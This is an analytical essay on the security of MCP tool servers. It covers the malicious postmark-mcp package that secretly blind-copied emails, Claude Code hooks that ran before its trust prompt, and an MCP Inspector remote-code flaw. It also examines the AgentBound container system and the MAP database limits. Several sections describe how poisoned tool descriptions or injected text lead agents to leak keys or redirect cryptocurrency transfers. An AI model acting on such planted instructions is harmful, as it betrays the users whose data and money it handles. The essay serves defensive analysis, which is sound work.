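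### Servers on somebody else's machine

GitHub offers its tool server both as a local program in a container and as a remote service that it hosts. The choice makes no difference to the leak in the Pacman case, because the server was not malicious in either form. It matters a great deal when the server's operator is the attacker, because the user cannot confine the remote program or stop the operator from replacing it.

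Approving a service guarantees little if an update later poisons its description, as Microsoft's scenario of an invoice service shows. The head of the team that owned the agent reviewed the service and approved it for production without a separate security review, and an update then poisoned its description.

Microsoft recommends an allowlist of approved publishers and enabling only the tools an agent needs. These are fixed rules, and an already approved service would pass them. Its other recommendations include a classifier that looks for hostile text in tool descriptions, data-loss rules that search call arguments for sensitive content, and alerts on unusual behaviour. These mostly depend on recognising that something is wrong. Microsoft also advises human approval for high-impact actions, such as sharing financial data outside the company.

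A pinned description would have exposed this update, but not an operator who left the description unchanged and began to keep or resell the bank details that customers send for checking. Customers can prevent such misuse only by not sending the data.

Information-flow control can enforce limits on what the agent sends. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't formally cover poisoned descriptions. But if the invoices' label doesn't allow the outside service to read them, the policy blocks the call, whatever text led the model to make it. The policy can't withhold the bank details, because the service needs them to do its job and their label has to let it read them.

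## The email server that copied every message to its author

In September 2025 a tool server that let AI agents send email began adding a hidden recipient to the messages. The server's own code did the harm, and the agent received no malicious instructions, unlike in the GitHub leak, where a harmless server carried out an outsider's instructions. The security company Koi, which found the program, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

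Postmark delivers email for businesses, such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, created a GitHub repository for an experimental Postmark tool server in June 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Somebody else copied the code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. After the discovery, Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

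The package's author field would have reassured a careful user. In the metadata shown in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), the field still named the person who created the genuine server as a Postmark employee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

### Ten days on npm

The copy first appeared on npm on 15 September, and its early versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16 added the hidden recipient on 17 September, according to The Hacker News' *First malicious MCP server found* (2025), and the last version, 1.0.18, came out the same day. Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer didn't answer, but had deleted the package by 25 September, when Koi published its findings.

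The harmless period lasted two days. Koi's report can give the impression of a longer history because it warns in general terms that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. Even the genuine code was only about three months old when somebody copied it. Postmark's statement that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions" gives the right number of versions, but they all came out within those two days.

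The dates also imply that the typical victim installed the package after the malicious code was added. That code was in the current release for about eight of the package's ten days. Anyone who installed the package during those days got the hidden recipient from the start and had no earlier version to compare it with. Errico and colleagues instead describe users who had set the server to run its latest version, a common practice, and so began leaking email without knowing it.

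Koi pointed out that deleting the package from npm doesn't remove installed copies, so a user who missed the news could have kept leaking email for months. Neither Koi nor Postmark reported how many people this affected.

Koi did estimate the scale, at 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day:

1,500 downloads a week × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

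Only the download figure is a measurement; Koi assumed the rest and openly called the result a guess. The Hacker News gives 1,643 as the total number of downloads, so the "weekly" figure covers nearly the package's whole life. The download count also isn't a count of users, because mirrors and security scanners fetch new npm packages automatically, and this package went through up to 19 releases in three days. Some downloads were presumably of the harmless versions.

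The server's code is another reason to suspect that 20% is too high. In the listing that Snyk published, the program stops at startup unless it has a working Postmark token, so every active copy needed a Postmark customer's token. If 1% of the 1,643 downloads were in active use, about 16 organisations would have leaked 160 to 800 emails a day. The 1% figure is no better supported than Koi's estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on one assumed percentage.

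Koi's description of the server copying "every email" is also too broad. In version 1.0.18, the code adds the hidden recipient in the tool for ordinary emails, but not in the tool that sends emails from stored templates. Neither tool reads the user's inbox, and a website that sends password resets directly through Postmark bypasses the tool server.

### What the agent asked for and what Postmark received

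Suppose a user asks the agent to send a meeting reminder, an example that Postmark uses in the documentation of its genuine server. With the malicious version, the three messages would contain the following:

| | Agent's request to the server | Server's request to Postmark | Server's reply to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | recipient@example.com | recipient@example.com | recipient@example.com |
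| Hidden copy | No such parameter | The attacker's address | Not mentioned |
| Subject | Meeting Reminder | Meeting Reminder | Meeting Reminder |
| Text | The reminder | The reminder | Not repeated |
| Readable by a message proxy | Yes | No | Yes |

After receiving the agent's request, the server added the attacker's address to the email and sent it to Postmark over a separate, encrypted connection. No agent received an instruction to copy the emails, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported that the new line "told agents" to do so. The agent couldn't have requested a hidden copy, because the tool has no parameter for one. The server's log listed only the recipient and the subject.

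Snyk compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 and found that the only notable difference was two fields added to the outgoing email, one for the hidden recipient and one for a reply-to address, which was the sender's own. The harmless and malicious versions would therefore have exchanged the same messages with the agent, apart from the ID that Postmark gives each email. The version number would not have revealed the change either, because release 1.0.18 still reported itself to applications as 1.0.0.

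As with the document converter, no rule based on the messages could have distinguished the two versions, and a pinned description would have shown no change. An approval prompt would have displayed the right recipient and the right text. FIDES, the planner that checks who may read data before a tool receives it, would also have allowed the call, as long as the named recipient was entitled to read the email.

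### Why an egress allowlist would have let the copy through

Koi complained that MCP had "No sandbox. No containment", but a sandbox would not necessarily have stopped the leak. An egress allowlist limited to Postmark's endpoints, for example, restricts network destinations, not the email addresses a message is sent to. Zealynx's *Postmark MCP supply chain attack* confuses the two when it argues that such an allowlist would have blocked the copy because the attacker's address would not have been on it.

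In the code that Snyk published, the server puts the intended recipient and the hidden one in the same request and passes it to Postmark's client library. According to Postmark's *Email API*, one request can include ordinary, copied and blind-copied recipients. Postmark then delivers the email to all of them, so the server did not need to contact the attacker's domain itself.

That route is an inference from the code and the documentation. Neither Koi nor Snyk published a recording of the network traffic, but the code makes another explanation unlikely.

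If the inference is right, the allowlist would have permitted the connection, since the server has to reach Postmark to send email. The amount of data would not have revealed the leak either, because the text leaves the user's machine only once and the extra address adds a few dozen bytes to the request. The user's network would have carried no traffic to the attacker's domain, so Snyk's advice to block that domain at egress would not have stopped the copies. For the same reason, the domain, which hosted a gift shop, would not have made the traffic look less suspicious to network monitoring, although BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* suggests that it did.

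Herkos' *The malicious server* reaches the same conclusion about an open-source security tool for MCP. The tool's message broker would not have seen the hidden recipient, and its isolation mode would have disabled the email server by cutting off the server's network access. This account is somewhat more credible because Herkos is conceding a limit of its own product.

A strict allowlist would also have broken the copied server's ability to attach files from any web address the agent supplied. An operator who wanted that feature would have had to allow more destinations than Postmark.

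Confinement would still have been worthwhile, since a container could have kept this unknown publisher's program away from SSH keys and other files. But Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) found no theft of such files, only the added recipient. A narrower credential would have prevented the GitHub leak but doesn't obviously help here, because the token that lets the server send an email also lets it add a hidden copy. Researchers have since tested leaks to permitted destinations under controlled conditions.

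### Where the hidden recipient was visible

Koi found the backdoor after its risk engine, which automatically monitors software for changes in behaviour, flagged version 1.0.16 of the package and its researchers examined the code. According to Koi, the new hidden recipient triggered the alert. Koi sells the engine, so its claim that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change deserves some caution.

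The malicious line was easy to understand. Semgrep notes that the attacker had not tried to obfuscate the code, and the email address was in plain text. Comparing the package with version 1.0.15 or with the genuine code on GitHub would have exposed the line. The GitHub comparison is more useful because it also works for someone installing the package for the first time. Semgrep also points out that installing the genuine server would have avoided the problem.

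Locking the package to a fixed version would have protected people who installed it in the first two days, but Zealynx warns that it would have kept later users on the malicious copy. Snyk recommended its own scanner, MCP-Scan, as a precaution, while acknowledging that the attack used a backdoor in the code and not a malicious prompt. A scanner that judges tool descriptions would not have detected the backdoor.

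Comparing versions helps users only if the warning reaches them before they install or run the new one. Koi says its engine caught the backdoor the moment it appeared, but the public report came eight days later. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, is dated 26 September. By then the package was no longer on npm, so the entry was mainly useful for finding copies that people had already installed.

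A proxy between the tool server and Postmark could have stopped the leak at the first email by comparing the recipients in the outgoing request with those in the agent's call. For this tool, the proxy could more simply refuse every request that contains a hidden copy, since the agent has no way to ask for one. This enforcement works even if nobody knows the attacker's address. Zealynx also recommends a similar check, in the item after its allowlist.

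Such a proxy takes more work than an allowlist. It has to read encrypted traffic, either by decrypting it with a certificate that the tool's program trusts or by holding the Postmark token and sending the emails itself. Somebody also has to write rules for each service, and an email tool that does offer blind copies would need the full comparison of recipients.

Postmark's own records could have revealed the copies afterwards. Postmark's *Messages API* lets a customer look up each sent email with all its recipients, including blind-copied ones, and search by recipient. Postmark's immediate reply to a sending request gives the ordinary recipient and a message ID but no blind-copied recipients, so even a log of these replies would have looked normal.

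Postmark keeps these records for 45 days by default, so the earliest copied emails would have remained visible until about 1 November, more than a month after Koi's report. A customer with the shortest retention period, seven days, would have lost the earliest ones the day before the report.

Postmark now publishes its genuine server on npm under ActiveCampaign's name. Since version 2.1.0, the server has attached the name and version of the connected AI application to every outgoing request and log line, which makes it easier to trace which agent sent an email. An impostor's program could omit or copy those labels, so a customer looking for hidden copies would still have to check each email's recipients.

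## Code that runs before the first message

The fake Postmark server copied emails while answering tool calls. A local server can do harm earlier, because the application has to start the server program before the two can exchange messages.

### From configuration file to first message

The configuration entry for the document converter might look like this:

```json
{ "mcpServers": {
    "converter": { "command": "npx", "args": ["example-converter"] } } }
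```

The application runs this command. If the package isn't on the machine yet, `npx` downloads it and any other packages it needs. Depending on the package manager's settings, scripts in those packages may run during installation. `npx` then starts the converter, whose start-up code can open files and connections immediately.

The application sends its first message only now. In the current version of MCP, this message can be the request for the tool list or an optional query about which protocol versions the server supports.

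| Stage | Outside code that can run | Messages so far |
|---|---|---|
| Application reads the configuration | None, unless the configuration itself triggers commands | None |
| Package manager installs the server | Installation scripts from any of the packages | None |
| Server process starts | The server's start-up code | None |
| Application sends its first request | The server's code for answering messages | One |

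Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the specification for local servers, also recommends that applications restart a server that exits unexpectedly. Start-up code can therefore run several times even if the server never answers a message.

The mcp-context-protector wrapper has to start a local server to get its descriptions for the user to review, so the server's code has already run by the time the user sees them.

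### Claude Code and the trust prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a project folder on the user's machine. The folder can contain settings that give everyone on a team the same tools and automations. One kind of automation, a hook, runs a command at a set point, for instance to format a file after each edit. A stranger's project can contain hooks too, so Claude Code asks at start-up whether the user trusts the folder.

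In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three vulnerability reports about code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In one, an attacker could put a hook in the settings of a repository that a developer downloaded to review a proposed change. Claude Code read those settings during start-up, before asking whether the developer trusted the repository, and the hook ran automatically. The other two cases were similar.

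Anthropic doesn't identify the three reports, and researchers have published more than three problems of this kind. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe two that they found. In one, a project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, and Claude Code ran a server's start command while the trust question was still on the screen. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, 19 days after receiving their report.

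The other flaw let a project redirect Claude Code's traffic, including the user's API key, to an attacker's server before the user had answered the trust question. Fixing it took two months. The key travelled on the connection that Claude Code normally uses to reach Anthropic's models, not through a tool server, so a proxy reading MCP messages would not have seen it.

Claude Code also ran other programs at start-up, and these had their own project settings. Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, found that Claude Code ran the version-control program Git before asking whether the user trusted the project, and that Git settings in a malicious project could make Git run further programs. An update removed the Git command responsible, but Claude Code still ran several others, and Nizry found another way to run code through them. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains'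 editors had much the same problem years earlier. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, even checking the version of the package manager Yarn could run code from the project.

Anthropic fixed its three cases by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or acts on project settings. This is enforcement, because the order is always the same and nothing has to recognise a malicious hook. The hard part is applying the delay everywhere, including to programs like Git that read the folder for Claude Code. Anthropic advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

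The fix doesn't limit what a project can do once the user accepts. Utevsky reports in *TrustFall* that Anthropic regards acceptance as consent to the project's whole configuration, including any tool servers it starts. Utevsky doesn't dispute this policy, but objects that the prompt in the version tested no longer mentioned those servers. Users can hardly give informed consent to programs they aren't told about in the prompt.

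Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that trusted projects could still run code in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex before the user typed anything. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

### The dispute over launching commands

Claude Code's repair changed when project commands could run. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objected to how MCP launches commands. Anthropic's official developer kits for MCP include code that starts a local server by running a command supplied by the application, without checking whether the command starts a tool server. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* explains that the command runs even if no working server results. The application may report an error, but only after the command has run.

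An application that runs a command its user chose is doing what the user asked, so the danger arises when someone else can supply the command. OX found web applications that let outsiders supply commands, some without a login. In the code editor Windsurf, a prompt injection could lead to a command running without any action by the user. OX says it ran commands on six production platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to developers.

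OX reports 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure is a poor measure of exposure because it includes copies used in applications that never let an outsider choose a command. OX's list of ten named products is better evidence. Two of the products share a vulnerability number, and OX had marked only three as patched at publication. SecurityWeek reported that developers had patched more than ten serious vulnerabilities, which doesn't match OX's list.

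According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. It argued that the launch mechanism is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to update its security guidance to recommend caution.

The Model Context Protocol project's security policy similarly states that a malicious local server has arbitrary code execution "by virtue of being run", and that the developer kit's standard input/output transport "is not a sandbox". Anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce that limit separately.

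Anthropic is right that starting a program is the purpose of this code. A command's name doesn't reveal whether the program is harmless, and no general check could determine that. But OX has a good case for safer defaults. If developers of many separate products make the same mistake, a warning in the documentation isn't preventing it. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, so developers can avoid the mistake, but each one has to know about it.

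The two sides also differ on how much the developer kits could fix. OX proposed that they run only commands declared in a manifest, or only those on an allowlist. SecurityWeek's account of the proposals adds an explicit "dangerous mode" and a sandbox for launched commands. These would give different amounts of protection:

- A manifest would stop an outsider's text from becoming a command, provided the outsider couldn't edit the manifest. Whoever wrote it could still choose a malicious program.
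- An allowlist of program names would be weak if it included `npx`, which can fetch and run almost any package. OX got around the allowlist of one product, Upsonic, through package launchers of this kind.
- A "dangerous mode" would make developers choose the risk deliberately, but it wouldn't make the launched program any safer.
- A sandbox would limit the damage even if the user had approved the wrong program.

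OX describes its proposal as a protocol-level change that would instantly protect every dependent project. However, the change would have to be made in the code that launches servers, because that code runs before any protocol message exists. Developers would also have to adopt the new version, and a strict default could break applications that have good reasons to start unusual servers.

### A debugging tool that could run commands

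MCP Inspector is an official tool for testing tool servers and examining their traffic. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy that connects the page to a server. If the server is local, the proxy also has to start it.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy in Anthropic's MCP Inspector didn't check who was sending it requests. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a malicious website could use this to run commands on a developer's machine if the developer visited the site while the Inspector was running. The attack didn't require a malicious tool server, because the proxy would launch any program it was asked to. Lumelsky also found copies of the Inspector exposed to the internet, but reported no real attacks.

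The vulnerability is CVE-2025-49596. Lumelsky rates its severity 9.4 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates it 9.6. Another researcher had reported it to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, about eleven weeks before the advisory of 13 June. Version 0.14.1 made the proxy require a session token, a secret that authorises the developer's own page, and refuse requests from websites outside a permitted list.

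The case shows a drawback of message inspection for local servers. Because such a server normally exchanges messages with the program that launched it, a proxy usually has to launch the server itself and so needs permission to run programs. A proxy installed for security or debugging therefore gives attackers another way into the machine if they can control it.

Model Context Protocol extends its sandboxing advice to proxies that start servers. It also recommends logging each launch and suggests running the proxy itself in a restricted environment.

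### Confinement before installation

An MCP message inspector can't prevent harm before the first message, because there is nothing for it to block. It might later detect something odd in a result, but by then the program could have sent stolen data over its own connection.

Users can give approval before the code runs, but this relies on them understanding what will run. Under Delimarsky's rule for one-click installation, the user would see `npx example-converter`, which includes the package's name but doesn't show what its code does. The rule also doesn't cover a project folder that comes with its own configuration, as in the Claude Code cases.

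Confinement doesn't depend on messages, so it can restrict code that runs before the first one, but it must be in place before that code starts. A launcher can set the restrictions and then start `npx` under them, so the installation scripts and the converter inherit the same limits. If `npx` runs normally and only the installed converter runs in a container, the installation scripts will already have run with the user's full access.

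Installation and normal use also need different permissions. The converter might use these:

| Phase | Network access | File access |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The package registry | An empty folder for the package |
| Normal use | None | The installed package, read-only, and the folder with the report |

A malicious installation script would then have none of the user's documents to steal. It could tamper with the converter, but the altered program would still run without a network connection. It could also damage the report, which the converter must be able to read and replace. The order of installation and confinement can be a weakness even in systems built for confinement. Bühler and colleagues' container system, AgentBox, installs a server before its network limits take effect.

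In the Claude Code cases, the restrictions would have had to cover the whole application from the moment it started, because Claude Code itself, rather than a tool server, ran the hooks and sent the API key. Claude Code's own sandbox applies to individual commands and leaves a more privileged process outside it.

If the developer had opened the malicious repository in a container with no personal files and an egress allowlist containing only Anthropic's API, the hook could still have damaged the project, but it couldn't have read the developer's SSH keys. The allowlist would also have blocked the attempt to send the API key to the attacker's server.

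The container's rules must come from outside the project. Datadog Security Labs includes development-container settings among the project files that can affect what code runs, so a developer who builds the container from an unfamiliar repository's settings lets whoever wrote them help choose the restrictions on that repository's code.

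## AgentBound, a container and a permission list for each tool server

In AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, a tool server's developer lists the kinds of access the server needs, and the user picks the specific folders, environment variables and network addresses it may reach. A container blocks all other access, and the server's code doesn't need to change.

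### From permission list to running server

The developer's list is a small file called an AgentManifest. It contains a short English description of the server and a set of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, running system commands or opening network connections. To draw up the vocabulary, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from the research literature and matched them to Android's app permissions. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone and added some that desktop programs need. One of these covers environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and API keys.

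For the document converter, the manifest would list `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.filesystem.write`, but no particular folder. The rest happens at launch:

1. The agent reads the manifest and asks the user for specific permissions, for instance read and write access to the folder with the report.
2. AgentBox, the part of the system that enforces the rules, aborts the launch if the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list.
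3. AgentBox creates a Docker container that holds only the approved folders and variables.
4. A start-up script in the container downloads the server's package and installs it.
5. The script looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and sets the container's firewall to block all other traffic.
6. The server starts and exchanges messages with the application as usual.

A developer can use the manifest for permissions that never change, such as the address of the one web service a server uses. If the folders differ from run to run, the user has to approve them each time.

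Installation runs before the network limits take effect because the container has to reach the package registry. Docker attaches folders and variables when it creates a container, so a malicious installation script could presumably read whatever the user has approved and send it anywhere, though it couldn't reach an SSH key outside the approved folders. Separate permissions for installation, like those in the earlier converter example, would prevent this leak.

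The firewall can also allow more than the user approved. The user approves a web address, but the firewall checks only IP addresses, which unrelated websites often share. Bühler and colleagues considered tools that filter by domain name, but rejected them as too heavy for a sandbox on a user's own machine.

### Stealing a key in three settings

To test AgentBox, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tries to steal the user's private SSH key, and ran it with increasing restrictions.

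| Setting | Server reads the key | Server sends the key out |
|---|---|---|
| No confinement | Yes | Yes |
| Network blocked | Yes | No |
| Files and network confined | No | No |

Under the middle setting, a server that has read the key but has no network access can still send it to the agent in a reply, and the agent may pass it to another tool. The reply crosses the message channel, so an inspector might find the key there. Keeping the file out of the container prevents the server from leaking the key through either the network or a reply.

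### Four servers from a public collection

Bühler and colleagues then tested AgentBox on four servers from a public collection of MCP attacks. A modified Google Maps server had harmless-looking tool descriptions but tried to contact an outside address disguised in its code instead of Google's. AgentBox blocked the connection because the permissions covered only Google's address. A weather server switched hosts in a similar way, and AgentBox blocked that too.

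AgentBox did not stop a tool poisoning attack from a time server. The server's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through a proxy address whenever it used a separate wallet server. The time server opened no forbidden file or connection, and the wallet server had permission to make the transfer. The substituted address, which Bühler and colleagues call "a benign value", is benign only in the sense that the permissions allow it, since the user's money still goes to the wrong place. Message inspection has a better chance of catching this attack because the instruction and the changed recipient both cross the message channel.

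The fourth server, for the messaging service WeChat, was vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The server needs its database to work, so AgentBox has to allow the server's database commands.

In these tests, Bühler and colleagues generated the manifests from the harmless originals and applied them to the malicious versions, which favours AgentBound. This fairly models a trusted server that becomes malicious in an update. But someone who installs a malicious server from the start, as most users of the fake Postmark package probably did, would get a manifest based on the attacker's code, which could list the attacker's host as a requirement. The protection would then depend on the user noticing a strange address in the approval dialog.

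### Ten challenge servers

The last set of tests used *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*, by the GitHub user harishsg993010, a training project with ten deliberately insecure servers.

| Challenge | Flaw | Result with AgentBox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic prompt injection | Hostile input reaches the model unchecked | Not blocked |
| 2. Tool poisoning | Tool descriptions hide instructions | Blocked |
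| 3. Excessive permission scope | Tools, including a file browser, reach more than their purpose requires | Blocked, though the paper also calls it out of scope |
| 4. Rug pull | A tool changes its description and behaviour after approval | Blocked |
| 5. Tool shadowing | A malicious server overrides a trusted server's tool | Blocked |
| 6. Indirect prompt injection | Outside data carries instructions to the model | Not blocked |
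| 7. Token theft | The server stores and handles access tokens insecurely | Not blocked |
| 8. Malicious code execution | The server runs code without checking it | Mitigated by limits on files and commands |
| 9. Remote access control | The server passes unchecked input to system commands | Mitigated by limits on files and commands |
| 10. Multi-vector attack | Several of these flaws together | Depends on which flaw the attacker uses |

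For the poisoned descriptions in challenges 2, 4 and 5, "blocked" means that AgentBox denied the access the attack needed. AgentBox doesn't remove the hostile text, so the model still reads it and could act on it in ways that don't require a forbidden file or connection.

Bühler and colleagues contradict themselves on challenge 3 (C.3). Their threat model puts it out of scope, as an example of an attack that only changes a tool's output to a fixed value, but their results list it as preventable because it interacts with system resources. The project's own guide describes a file tool with too much access, which fits the results much better, so the threat model may cite the wrong challenge.

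The AgentBound paper counts nine attacks blocked across the two public collections, which together contain 14 servers. The total is nine only if Challenge 10 is included. The paper also concludes that AgentBox stopped every attack that targeted system resources and exceeded the server's permissions, but working access control does this almost by definition. The useful finding is that Docker enforced the rules on real servers without changes to their code.

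The tests don't show how good the permissions would be in practice. Bühler and colleagues wrote the manifests for the ten challenge servers by hand during testing, and one tester gave all the approvals.

### How much access servers need

A strict container is useful only if servers can do their work inside it. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 of the servers with the most GitHub stars on PulseMCP, a large directory. According to these manifests, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files, 49.3% write files and 30.6% accept incoming connections.

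About one popular server in six could therefore run with no outgoing network access, like the document converter. At least 57% need both outgoing connections and file reading, because the two shares add up to 157%. For these servers, the choice of folders and hosts matters much more than the list of capabilities.

Other studies found lower shares. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for calls to sensitive functions. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, used a language model to label 4,806 servers that they could start. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, labelled 1,127 individual tools from 71 code repositories.

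| Study | Unit | Network access | File access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | 296 popular servers | 83.1% | 74.1% (reading) |
| Li and colleagues | 2,562 servers | 56.1% | 23.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,806 servers | Not counted | 44.3% |
| Tan and colleagues | 1,127 tools | 44.4% | 18.1% |

Popular servers may need more access, but the studies also used different methods. Li and colleagues skipped third-party libraries, so they would have missed a server that opens files only through a library. Tan and colleagues counted tools rather than servers, and a server with one file tool may have ten others that never touch a file.

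The results also depend on the permission vocabulary used. When Bühler and colleagues had their generator describe the same 296 servers in Android's vocabulary, the share described as reading files fell from 74.1% to 50.3%, and the share described as having internet access rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. Part of the difference arises because Android's permission for reading files covers only certain storage. The percentages are reliable enough to show that network and file access are common, but not to determine whether a particular server needs them.

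Tan and colleagues compared the declared capabilities of 33 repositories with the outgoing traffic they observed in test runs. In 14 repositories, the tools' metadata suggested network use but the test triggered none. In four, the test showed signs of network use that the metadata hadn't suggested. A manifest based only on a short test run could therefore leave out access the server needs later.

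### How accurate the generated manifests are

Few servers come with a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator to write a first draft. A language model reads the server's code and documentation five times, each time listing the capabilities it finds with a reason for each. A second model merges the five drafts. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, and the API calls cost $99.25 for 296 servers in both vocabularies.

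The abstract puts the accuracy at 80.9%. This figure comes from the developers of the 96 most popular servers, whom Bühler and colleagues asked to review the generated manifests. Seventeen accepted their manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 didn't reply. The accuracy appears to cover only the 21 who reached a decision:

17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 81%

These 21 were not a random sample, because developers chose whether to answer, and Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the result. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 92%.

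One developer objected that the generator had listed file reading for a server that only called web services. Another wanted access to the specific variables the server used, not to environment variables in general. AgentBound does ask the user for specific variables at launch, so the second complaint is more about the manifest than the enforcement.

For a closer check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. That is 17 entries per server, although the published vocabulary has 18 capabilities. Two manifests also agree when both leave a capability out, and most servers need only a few of the 17, so an empty manifest would score well too. By the stricter measure of whole manifests, 28 of the 48 (58%) were identical to the handwritten ones, and another 14 differed in one capability.

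The 29 disagreements consist of 23 missing capabilities and six unnecessary ones. A missing capability stops part of the server from working until somebody adds it, while an unnecessary one gives a malicious server more room. On these counts, the generator errs mostly on the safe side. The paper also reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, which don't fit. If *T* is the number of correctly listed capabilities across all 48 servers, then:

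precision = *T* / (*T* + 6)

recall = *T* / (*T* + 23)

Recall must be the lower of the two, whatever *T* is. The published values may be averages over servers, but the paper doesn't describe them that way. The developers' replies also suggest that recall is the higher of the two, since none of them reported a missing capability. The generator seems good enough to produce a draft that a developer then corrects, which is how Bühler and colleagues recommend using it.

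### The costs of running in a container

Bühler and colleagues timed five servers with and without AgentBox. The container added 89 to 321 milliseconds to start-up time on a MacBook and 181 to 433 milliseconds on a Linux virtual machine. The relative increase was largest for the Google Maps server, whose start-up time on Linux rose from 76 to 395 milliseconds.

After start-up, AgentBox adds almost no delay. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on the MacBook and 0.29 on Linux when reading a variable, reading a file, writing a file and fetching text from the web. An application usually starts a server once per session, and each reply from a language model takes far longer than either delay.

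The start-up times don't include downloading and installing the package, which happens inside the container before the server is ready, or the time the user spends answering permission requests. Someone who works on a different project every day has to approve new folders every day, and may stop reading the dialogs, as users of other agents have done. Bühler and colleagues didn't study how people respond to these requests.

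### What AgentBox has to trust

AgentBox relies on Docker, on the parts of the Linux kernel that isolate containers and filter their traffic, and on the software that runs Python and JavaScript packages. An attacker who finds a flaw in Docker could bypass every permission. Bühler and colleagues suggest adding AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems that enforce access rules, as a second barrier.

The fine-grained rules cover only files, environment variables and network hosts. A container either has access to a camera or doesn't, and a server with access can use the camera at any time. Finer control of devices, location, notifications and the clipboard would need a separate trusted program on the user's computer, which Bühler and colleagues describe but haven't built.

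### Permitted use and intended use

The poisoned time server and the SQL injection both exploited a server that was allowed to do more than anyone intended. Narrower permissions can reduce this excess access, but they often have to be applied somewhere other than the container.

AgentBox can control whether a server receives a database password, but it can't limit what the database allows the holder of that password to do. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public tool servers that use a database and found that 207 (81.5%) request more authority than their code needs. Setup instructions for 47 servers asked for full administrator rights, although 31 of these servers only read and inserted data.

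Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a server that was meant only to produce reports but whose password gave it administrator rights on the database. After hostile text influenced the agent, the server deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command as a normal one from an authorised account.

Their system, MAP, adds a check on the machine that runs both the server and the database. An administrator gives each server process a ceiling, which can be reading, writing or administration, in increasing order. MAP reads every outgoing database command, works out which of the three classes it belongs to, and lets it through only if

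class of the command ≤ ceiling of the process

Once its permissions were capped at reading, the server could no longer delete the table. The check added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. Giving each server its own database account with few rights would provide much of the same protection, and Ma and colleagues call this a strong alternative. They developed MAP because many servers share one account, so the database cannot distinguish them.

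MAP doesn't restrict which tables or rows a permitted command can read. An SQL injection that reads another customer's records is still a read, so a read-only limit wouldn't stop it. Preventing it requires access rules in the database or a fix to how the server handles input.

The same problem affects files, but the operating system can do more about it. Huang and colleagues looked for tools that an attacker can direct to files they have no reason to access. In Anthropic's Git tool server, a tool for adding files to the next commit accepted paths outside the project. A later call to display the pending changes could then return the user's SSH keys. The server was not malicious, and the user would have approved two ordinary Git operations. A January 2026 release fixed the flaw.

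For each suspected case, Huang and colleagues worked out the smallest set of folders that the tool needed. They then ran the attack without a sandbox, a harmless call inside the sandbox, and the attack inside the sandbox. A case had to pass all three tests to count as confirmed. The sandbox therefore stopped the attack and let the harmless call work in all 150 confirmed cases, but this isn't a 100% success rate. The results show that a sandbox can often contain a careless tool without breaking it, at least for the one harmless call in each test.

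Those limits were specific to each tool, whereas AgentBound's permissions apply to a whole server. If one of a server's tools writes files and another only reads them, both run in a container with write access. Huang and colleagues propose that MCP let each tool declare the files it needs, so that an application could show the declaration to the user and enforce it. A server would then need separate confinement for each call, and somebody would have to approve a longer list of permissions.

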